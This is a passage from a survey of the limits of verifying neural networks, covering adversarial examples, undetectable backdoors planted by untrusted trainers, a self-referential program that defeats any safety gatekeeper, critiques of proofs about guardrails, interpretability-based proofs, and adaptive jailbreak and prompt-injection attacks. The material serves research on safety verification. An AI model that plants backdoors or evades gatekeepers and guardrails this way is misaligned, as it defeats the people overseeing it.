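The obvious reply is that photographs are not points spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues also have a theorem for pictures whose n values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible pictures. A random picture from that class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of a differently labelled picture, with probability at least

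1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is. If every possible picture is equally likely, including pure static, U is 1 and the guarantee at ε = 1 is 99.97%. But if the pictures in the class use only half of the range of each of 3,072 values, U is 2^3072, or about 10^925, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18.4. A change that large moves every value by a third of its range, which anyone would notice.

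Real photographs are probably much more concentrated than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and nobody can calculate U for them. The formula is also uninformative at the limit RobustBench uses, 8/255 per value, because it gives a probability below zero even when U is 1. The formula also counts a nearby picture as adversarial whenever its label differs, even if the new label is correct.

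Shafahi and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the number of pixels matters less than the variety of the images. They enlarged handwritten digits to 56 by 56 pixels, or 3,136 values, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. Classifiers for the enlarged digits were much harder to fool than those for CIFAR-10. They call the question in their paper's title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how a change is measured.

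Other theorems start from different assumptions about the data. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Fawzi and colleagues proved that every classifier has adversarial examples if a smooth function generates the images from normally distributed random inputs. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) assumes that the data fill only a low-dimensional part of the space. An attacker can then move an input off the data in many directions, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove in the same paper that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust if the examples are dense enough.

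Changes this small do not appear to fool people. This is compatible with the theorems, which relate how far away errors are to how often they occur, since Ford and colleagues note that networks are clearly worse than people at recognising noisy images. With the same noise, moving a flat boundary from 0.23 away to 1 away requires the error rate to fall from 1% to about 8 in 10²⁴. Human vision might be that reliable in the relevant sense, but no test could confirm it, and nobody can compute a gradient for a person's visual system to search for errors.

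Networks also seem to have room to improve before geometry limits them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3.

### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

Geometry limits which classifiers can exist. A second group of results concerns classifiers that exist but take too much computation to find or check. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of training examples is enough to find one, given unlimited computing time.

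They then constructed a task in which computing time is the obstacle to robust learning. A simple linear classifier learns the task accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier also exists, but no efficient "statistical query" algorithm can learn one. Such algorithms access the data only through approximate averages, and most practical training methods roughly fit this description. Later in 2018, with Yin Tat Lee, they replaced the restriction on the algorithm with the standard cryptographic assumption that some programs can stretch a short random number into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness.

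These theorems show that a lack of robustness need not come from the data or the model's design. However, the tasks in them are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising trucks is similar. The theorems are also about learning a robust classifier, so they don't rule out verifying one that already exists.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) come closer to verification in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a secret mechanism with which it can change the answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The paper has two main results:

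- If secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, a company can plant a backdoor in any model that customers cannot find by running it. They cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the mechanism.
- For one training method, called random Fourier features, even a customer with all the parameters and the training data has no efficient test for the backdoor. This method picks the first layer at random and fits only the last. The proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, an assumption that some modern encryption also relies on.

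The second result implies that no efficient, sound verifier can certify that honestly trained models of this kind are robust, even if they are. Such a verifier could never certify a model with the backdoor, because every input to that model has an adversarial example nearby. If it could certify the honest models, running it would reveal which models have backdoors, which the theorem rules out.

This applies to models that an untrusted party built by that method. A customer can still demand a different kind of model, such as one trained to have tight interval bounds. If a sound verifier proves that the answer is constant within some radius of an image, no backdoor can change it within that radius. Randomised smoothing is another option, because its guarantee holds for the vote over noisy copies of the image whatever the underlying network does. A customer may therefore be able to disable a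 backdoor without finding out whether there was one.

### Rice's theorem

Enough computing power would remove all of these difficulties, but no algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

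Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this kind of reasoning to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which of them may run. A program must never perform a forbidden operation, called "opening the safe". Suppose a gatekeeper were always right. Someone could then write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "allowed", and does nothing otherwise. Either verdict would be wrong, so no such gatekeeper exists.

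Pérez-Acle also asks which facts about programs always have finite evidence that a machine can check:

| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes to do so is evidence that it does. No similar kind of evidence covers every program that never opens it. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not been able to prove. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any feasible test run.

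### Why a fixed network is decidable

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single trained classifier. There are 256^3072, or about 10^7398, possible CIFAR-10 images, and trying them all would settle any question about the network's answers. Complete verifiers can also settle questions about continuous regions of inputs. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, as the NP-completeness of the verification problem suggests.

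Verifying a language model with a fixed input limit is decidable for the same reason. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are about 10^4699 full-length prompts. Undecidability is relevant when a system can run for an unlimited time with unlimited memory, or when someone wants one method that works for every possible program.

Pérez-Acle's paper addresses this objection. If every program must stop after T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps and observe the result. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that in the worst case, because a program can again run the gatekeeper on itself and do the opposite of the verdict. A machine with m bits of memory has up to 2^m states, so a gatekeeper that is always right about such machines needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them.

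This bound is serious for long-running programs but has little bearing on classifiers. Johnson's small network does about 308,000 multiplications to classify a picture, then stops. Its behaviour on one picture is therefore easy to check, and the difficulty comes from the number of pictures. Even for general programs, the bound describes the worst case. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction arises mostly in programs built to cause it.

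*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that the limits on verification hold even for finite hardware, citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether some finite structure, of any size, makes it true. But verifying a particular machine means checking a statement about one structure of known size, which is decidable. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying a fixed system on finite hardware, though the check may still require far too much computation.

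### Arguments from Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a fixed, sound system of proof can't prove K(x) > n for any string x once n is large enough.

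Suppose the system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some specific string has complexity above n. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one for a given n, and print the string. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. For large n the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proof that the string requires a longer program.

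In April 2026, Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applied this to AI safety. Let x be a record of an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy, and let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan's theorem is that for large enough n, a fixed proof system can never prove the combined statement

P(x) and K(x) > n

The paper uses Chaitin's proof, which is valid, but the proof does not support the paper's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above some level of complexity. The statement that a record is both compliant and above that level is unprovable because the claim about complexity is unprovable, and a verifier only needs to prove compliance.

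A policy might require that a car's speed not exceed 50 km/h. If the input is a camera image with millions of random-looking bits and the output is "30", the complexity of the whole record is enormous, and no proof system of modest size can establish how large it is. But checking compliance only requires comparing 30 with 50. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but the conclusion appears to rule out a fixed verifier that checks such proofs.

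### The proof about guardrails

Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) inspired Hasan's paper. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the work in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. Vassilev's paper concerns guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a chatbot from responding to harmful requests.

The preprint models guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The argument has three steps:

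1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so for some blocked prompts x it is true that "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n".
3. By Chaitin's argument, the checker cannot prove this statement about any x once n is large.

The theorem is that for every checker, some true statement has no proof that the checker accepts. Vassilev's conclusion that there are prompts that will evade any policy doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. The policy also blocks the prompts in the proof by definition.

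The stronger claim can't be true without further assumptions. Suppose a chatbot can only return one of 100 replies that its developers have read and approved. If none of those replies contains instructions for a bomb, no prompt can make the chatbot give them. This finite guardrail is perfectly robust, although the chatbot is much less useful than a normal one. A valid theorem would have to require that the system be useful to some degree, and this one does not.

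The preprint also has a second version of the theorem for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. Its proof includes the case where short programs can output every blocked prompt. In that case the statement about compression is false for every blocked prompt, and the theorem holds only because the checker does not prove false statements.

NIST's public summary, released on June 9, 2026, went further than the theorem by presenting the proof as showing that every AI system will break its rules if given a suitable prompt. Help Net Security put the claim in a headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. The claim may be true of every useful chatbot now on the market, but the evidence for that comes from successful attacks rather than from the proof. The release's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when they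 fail is reasonable whether or not the proof supports it.

### Models that are built to be provable

The fact that no method can verify every program doesn't rule out verifying a particular one. A program is easy to clear if it contains no instruction for opening the safe and cannot run other code. Pérez-Acle's program defeats one particular gatekeeper by doing the opposite of that gatekeeper's verdict, but a gatekeeper that may refuse programs it can't prove safe will refuse it. Such a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program.

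Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, makes a similar distinction for a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters. A gate accepts or rejects each change. Let δ be the share of unsafe changes that it accepts and a the share of safe ones. If the gate is a classifier that judges changes by features on which safe and unsafe ones overlap, then

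a ≤ C · δ^β

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. To keep the total risk finite over an unlimited number of steps, δ must shrink. If it shrinks as 1/n² at step n, and β is 3/4, the values of a add up to no more than 2.6 × C, however long the system runs. The gate eventually blocks almost all improvements. Scrivens acknowledges that this can fail if δ shrinks more slowly, but a separate limit holds for any finite number of steps. In one example with a million steps, a classifier could accept at most about 87 safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that uses proofs.

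The simplest gate of the second kind starts from a system known to be safe by a margin m. Suppose a proof shows that changing the parameters by a distance d changes the system's behaviour by at most L · d. Every change shorter than m/L is then safe, and the gate accepts only those. If m = 2 and L = 4, for instance, it accepts only changes shorter than 0.5. The gate therefore rejects every unsafe change, but it also rejects many longer changes that are safe.

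The limit on classifiers does not apply to this gate, even though the gate is also a yes-or-no rule. The limit assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap wherever the gate is applied, but no change within that distance is unsafe. The designer has to find a region where the two don't overlap and prove that they don't.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable numbers. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but L was an estimate. If the true value is higher, some changes it accepts could be unsafe. With a proven value of L, the method worked for at most 17,408 adjustable numbers.

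## Very small networks that remain hard to explain or bound (2024 to 2026)

Even a network small enough to run on every possible input can be hard to explain, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle to verification. Since 2024, researchers have tested this on networks with a few thousand parameters or fewer. They can often prove something about such a network by brute force. A compact proof, which reaches a similar result with far less computation, is harder to find, and a complete explanation, which attributes none of the network's success to luck, is harder still.

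### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

The brute-force proof consists of running the network on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences and counting the correct answers. On average the networks got 99.92% right. This figure covers every possible input, whereas most of the proofs about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks cover limited ranges. But the proof takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each further number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. The team could feasibly run it only for sequences of up to four numbers.

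To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do the task. They used mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's parameters into an algorithm people can follow. The attention step of a transformer takes a weighted average of information from all positions in the input. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence (5, 40, 12, 37), the 40 gets about 40 times the weight of the 37, so the network mostly copies the 40 to its output. The task is harder for (39, 40, 39, 39), where the 40 gets only about 53% of the weight.

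Because attention produces an average, a proof can skip most sequences. If the network is right about (5, 40, 5, 37), (12, 40, 12, 37) and a few similar sequences, it must also be right about (5, 40, 12, 37). The proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and there are on the order of 64³, or 262,144, such combinations. However, if the network fails on one of these simpler sequences, the proof must count every sequence that depends on it as a possible error.

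Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by bounding parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much looser. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two parts, y and 10 − y + z, with y between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. The lead is never below 10, but each part has a minimum of 0, so adding the minimums gives a bound of only 0. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of the second part over z, which is 10.5 − y, into the first. The first part is then always 10.5 and the remainder is at least −0.5, which gives the exact minimum of 10.

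The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Bound parts separately, with the averaging trick | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Bound parts separately, without the trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the strength of the proof changes. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally used more knowledge of the network's mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be better for networks that more closely fitted the researchers' simplified description.

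After Gross and colleagues had described the main mechanism in these networks, what remained looked like noise, and it undermined their shortest proofs. They call this problem "structureless errors". Small errors with random signs mostly cancel, but a proof that does not account for the signs has to assume that the errors all add up. In these networks, the table of attention scores is nearly all one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. The table is a product of several matrices, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case.

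### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, has taken this approach. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks even smaller than the ones above. It contains four families of transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and each family is trained on one simple task. The family ARC has studied longest is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

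The largest of these networks that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has failed to reach the same understanding of the next one it has seriously worked on, which has 432 parameters.

The smallest case has ten parameters and a list of two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. The network reads the numbers one at a time and keeps two internal values, h₁ and h₂, which start at zero. ARC built a perfect version by hand. For each new number x, it computes

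new h₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x)

new h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)

At the end, the network scores the first position as h₁ − h₂ and the second as h₂ − h₁. For the list (3, 5), the internal values are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

This always works. After the first number, a, the difference h₁ − h₂ equals a, whether a is positive or negative. After the second number, b, the internal values are therefore ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), and the first position's score is b − a, which is positive exactly when a is the smaller number.

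The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but its weights don't match exactly. If every pair (a, b) is a point in a plane, the correct border between the two answers is the diagonal line a = b. The ReLUs divide the plane into six wedges, and inside each one the difference between the two scores is a simple weighted difference of a and b. In four of the wedges, checking which weight is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the diagonal, and there the weights agree only to about 1 part in 2,048. The network's border is therefore tilted by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian at each end. The test inputs come from a bell curve, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the error rate is

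(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation took a few operations, whereas a tester would need tens of thousands of runs to get an equally precise figure.

ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete, using a method called surprise accounting. The method assigns bits to every fact the explanation checks, one for each yes-or-no check that could easily have gone the other way. Here the signs and rough sizes of the weights add 14 bits, the comparisons in four wedges add 4, and the two close matches add 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to the parameters, and judges that 40 plausibly meets this condition.

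Checking each wedge-shaped region separately does not scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, which handles lists of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to analyze many regions together. This analysis let ARC build an improved version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### What goes wrong at 432 parameters

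The 432-parameter network has 16 internal values, or neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Parts of it are quite readable. Two of its neurons, which ARC numbers 2 and 4, approximately compute

new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

With the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair of neurons goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). Their sum is 3, then 3, then 5, which at each step is the largest number so far. Three other neurons build on this pair. One computes how far the latest number is below the largest so far, and the other two do the same with one recent number left out of the maximum. This is useful because when the omitted number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate.

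The trained network has only 16 neurons, but ARC has explained just five of them. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the neurons to anything in the hand-built version. The five explanations are approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. As with the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, a roughly correct description does not produce an accurate figure for the whole network.

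Existing verifiers could probably settle narrow questions about this network, such as whether its answer stays the same when each number in one list moves slightly, because written out over ten steps it has 160 ReLUs, about half as many as one ACAS Xu network. Computing its exact accuracy over all lists would be harder, since 160 ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, cases, and explaining the network completely would be harder still.

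Several readers replied to ARC's post with partial explanations. One found a formula that closely fits the behaviour of four neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another described how the whole internal state changes over time. These findings came largely from watching the network run. ARC wants an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from the weights, and none of the replies included one.

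### A mechanistic estimate instead of a proof

ARC's challenge for the 432-parameter network is to estimate its accuracy from its parameters at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications. With 10,000 runs, or 29 million multiplications, sampling typically estimates the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A single mechanistic estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

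This is a much weaker demand than a proof. A valid proof that accuracy is at least 95% guarantees that bound, while an estimate of 95% can be too high or too low, with no guaranteed limit on the error for a particular network. Unlike a proof, an estimate may assume that unexplained noise mostly cancels. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always match sampling if it gets suitable advice about the network's structure. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, this advice could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person, because an algorithm will use it. Even so, ARC says it would consider matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough.

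The approach seems to offer little benefit for estimating ordinary accuracy, since sampling already works well. It would be more valuable for failures so rare that a feasible test finds none. Sampling then gives an estimate of zero whether the true rate is one in a billion or one in a billion billion, but the parameters might still contain evidence of the difference. ARC's long-term plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate on a model that training has pushed towards low estimates, which is harder than being accurate on average.

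### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating these probabilities on models with one, two and four layers. They generated random text of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or computer code, and measured how often a model's top choice for the next token was a particular unlikely token. They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

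The more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is common, then corrects for the change. If an input has a true probability of one in a million and the method draws it one time in ten, each appearance counts as 1/100,000. The average is then 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. However, the method has to find inputs that cause the rare output. If they are too well hidden, it estimates the probability as zero, just as an attack would fail to find them.

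The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such an input. One version records the model's internal values just before the output on ordinary runs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare token. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because training against importance sampling is much the same as adversarial training and would miss the same failures.

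Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a problem with that comparison. Many estimates were zero, where the scoring formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

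They also introduce a method that approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, which is common enough to sample. The method takes these steps among the model's internal values instead of among texts. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When the score penalized underestimates much more, recombination could win, because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer that bias, but neither method gives an upper limit on the true rate.

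### Success with random networks

The clearest progress since AlgZoo concerns untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported a mechanistic method that outperforms sampling on wide networks with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a plain layered network like Johnson's image classifier.

The method starts from averages that have exact formulas. If z follows a standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it from ten thousand samples would give a typical error of 0.006. In a wide random network, the input to each neuron is a sum of many small contributions, so it roughly follows a bell curve. The program works through the layers, tracking the averages, the correlations between neurons and, in versions that use more computation, further corrections for departures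 from the bell curve. It approximates the distribution of the values rather than computing limits on them, as bound propagation does, so the result can be accurate but is not guaranteed.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, their best method eventually needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof is for networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, but experiments with ReLUs agreed with it. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

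The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that accuracy.

With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling. The method saves arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current programs often take longer to run. The main limitation is that training gives the weights structure. Particular combinations of neurons can then matter a great deal, and a method that begins with bell curves and small corrections will miss them. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, still missing, would update the estimate as training changes the weights, and ARC expects it to be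 much harder. The method works on a random network with hundreds of thousands of weights, while a trained one with 432 is still unsolved, so the amount of structure that training has put into a network seems to matter more here than its size.

### Checking the explanations themselves

Most interpretability researchers seek only a partial explanation, such as what one part of a large model responds to. Two September 2026 papers from the Technical University of Munich use verification methods to check whether such findings still hold when the input changes slightly.

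*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* examines networks trained to stand in for a layer of a language model. Researchers use them because single neurons in the model often respond to several unrelated things. The stand-in is trained to reproduce what the layer computes using only a few active features at a time, and researchers label each feature by the inputs that activate it. In the paper's main example, the strongest features for a request concern growing a pathogen culture. After a small paraphrase, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on the labels would have let the request through.

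The effect appeared in all five families of models in the study. After one word was replaced by a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features stayed in the top 20, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. After a full rephrasing, 5 to 14 did. These changes do not prove that the labels are wrong, because the model itself may have reacted to the new wording. GPT-2, for example, changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

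The paper therefore also bounds how far a stand-in's output can differ from the layer it replaces. Training a GPT-2 stand-in with these bounds in mind cut the certified difference by about 90%, but the verifier could still prove only that 2 or 3 of the top 20 features stay in place. The bounds also cover less than the phrase "formal guarantees" suggests, because the verifier considers only a region around values from sampled inputs at each layer, and nobody has shown that these regions fit together through the whole model. Even a faithful stand-in could lack a feature for something dangerous.

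*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* checks a published claim that two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 detect repeated words. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each compute their own weighted average. On 60 test sentences with a repeated name, the method certified that the head's main focus stays the same under very small changes in 100% of cases for one head and 1.7% for the other.

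A missing certificate does not show that the focus moves, but in this layer the certified rates were generally close to the rates at which attacks failed, so most of the gap is probably real. Even four times the radius is only about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, and at that size neither head could be certified on any sentence. The guarantee therefore covers only very small numerical changes to the sentence and does not extend to replacing a single word.

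The paper's smallest experiment shows that a head with steady attention is not necessarily a useful one. It used a network with 1,218 parameters and two heads, trained to spot repetition. Removing either head left ordinary accuracy at 100%. One head had steadier attention and a larger effect on the loss, so a common rule for shrinking networks would have kept it. But the network did better under attack with the other head, whose attention moved because it was following the repeated item. Over 20 training runs, choosing the head by the certificates gave 84.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5% for the common rule.

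## Language models under attack and under test (2022 to 2026)

Developers would have less need to explain or verify a model if its worst mistakes disappeared as it became more capable. Go is a good test of whether this happens, because the best programs play far better than any person and the rules make it clear who has won.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is ahead, and a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations before each move. An idealised version of this training provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so easy ways to beat such a program seemed unlikely.

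Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the parameters. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would look for KataGo's weaknesses instead of imitating KataGo. The first program trained this way got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained a new opponent.

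The new opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which probably makes it much stronger than the best human players, the opponent still won 1,007 of 1,052 games. Even at 10 million steps per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of its games.

KataGo beats professionals, but it loses to a program that amateurs can beat. A player's average strength is therefore a poor guide to how well it does against an opponent that has studied its mistakes.

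Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training games.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained a defending program against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved defender.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a type that builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer.

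They then trained new opponents against the defended programs. Each row of the table is for a different opponent.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
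| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five opponents used variants of the ring attack. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one could still lose to another. Training the opponent that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defending program.

The defences did make attacks harder. That same opponent won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a faster way of generating varied attacks might make a full defence practical. These results come from one game and mostly from one training method, but they show that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail in ways a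 beginner could avoid.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences against both kinds of attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They got past most of these defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

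Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped break the image defences described earlier, were among the 14 authors. Carlini was by then at Anthropic, and several others worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. All three companies need working defences for their own products. As with images, resisting a fixed list of attacks is no evidence of resisting new ones. The argument depends on these particular defeats, because Vassilev's theorem about guardrails does not prove that every defence must fail in this way.

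Language models have nevertheless become harder to attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that the success rate of prompt injection fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high, according to developers' own results. Many leading models now resist most older jailbreaks, although people keep finding new ones. In one project, members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

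The reported rates count an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred will succeed more than 99% of the time. A developer could therefore accurately report 5%, 40% or 99% for the same model, depending on whether it allows one, ten or a hundred attempts.

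*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem, among others, in published comparisons. An attack success rate also depends on which harmful requests the testers try, what they let the attacker do, and who or what judges the replies. The judge is often another language model, which also makes mistakes. If one method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, the first is better only if both figures measure the same thing, and Chouldechova and colleagues show that in many studies they do not. The decline that Bengio and colleagues describe is probably real, but its exact size is less certain than the percentages suggest.

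### What a verifier would have to check

A proof that a model has some property would end the contest between attackers and defenders over that property, but according to Bengio and colleagues, proofs of safety properties can't currently be scaled to large models. For an image classifier, verifiers can try to prove that the label stays the same for every image within ε of a photograph. Language models usually lack such a simple property and such a simple set of inputs, which makes them hard to verify even apart from the computation required.

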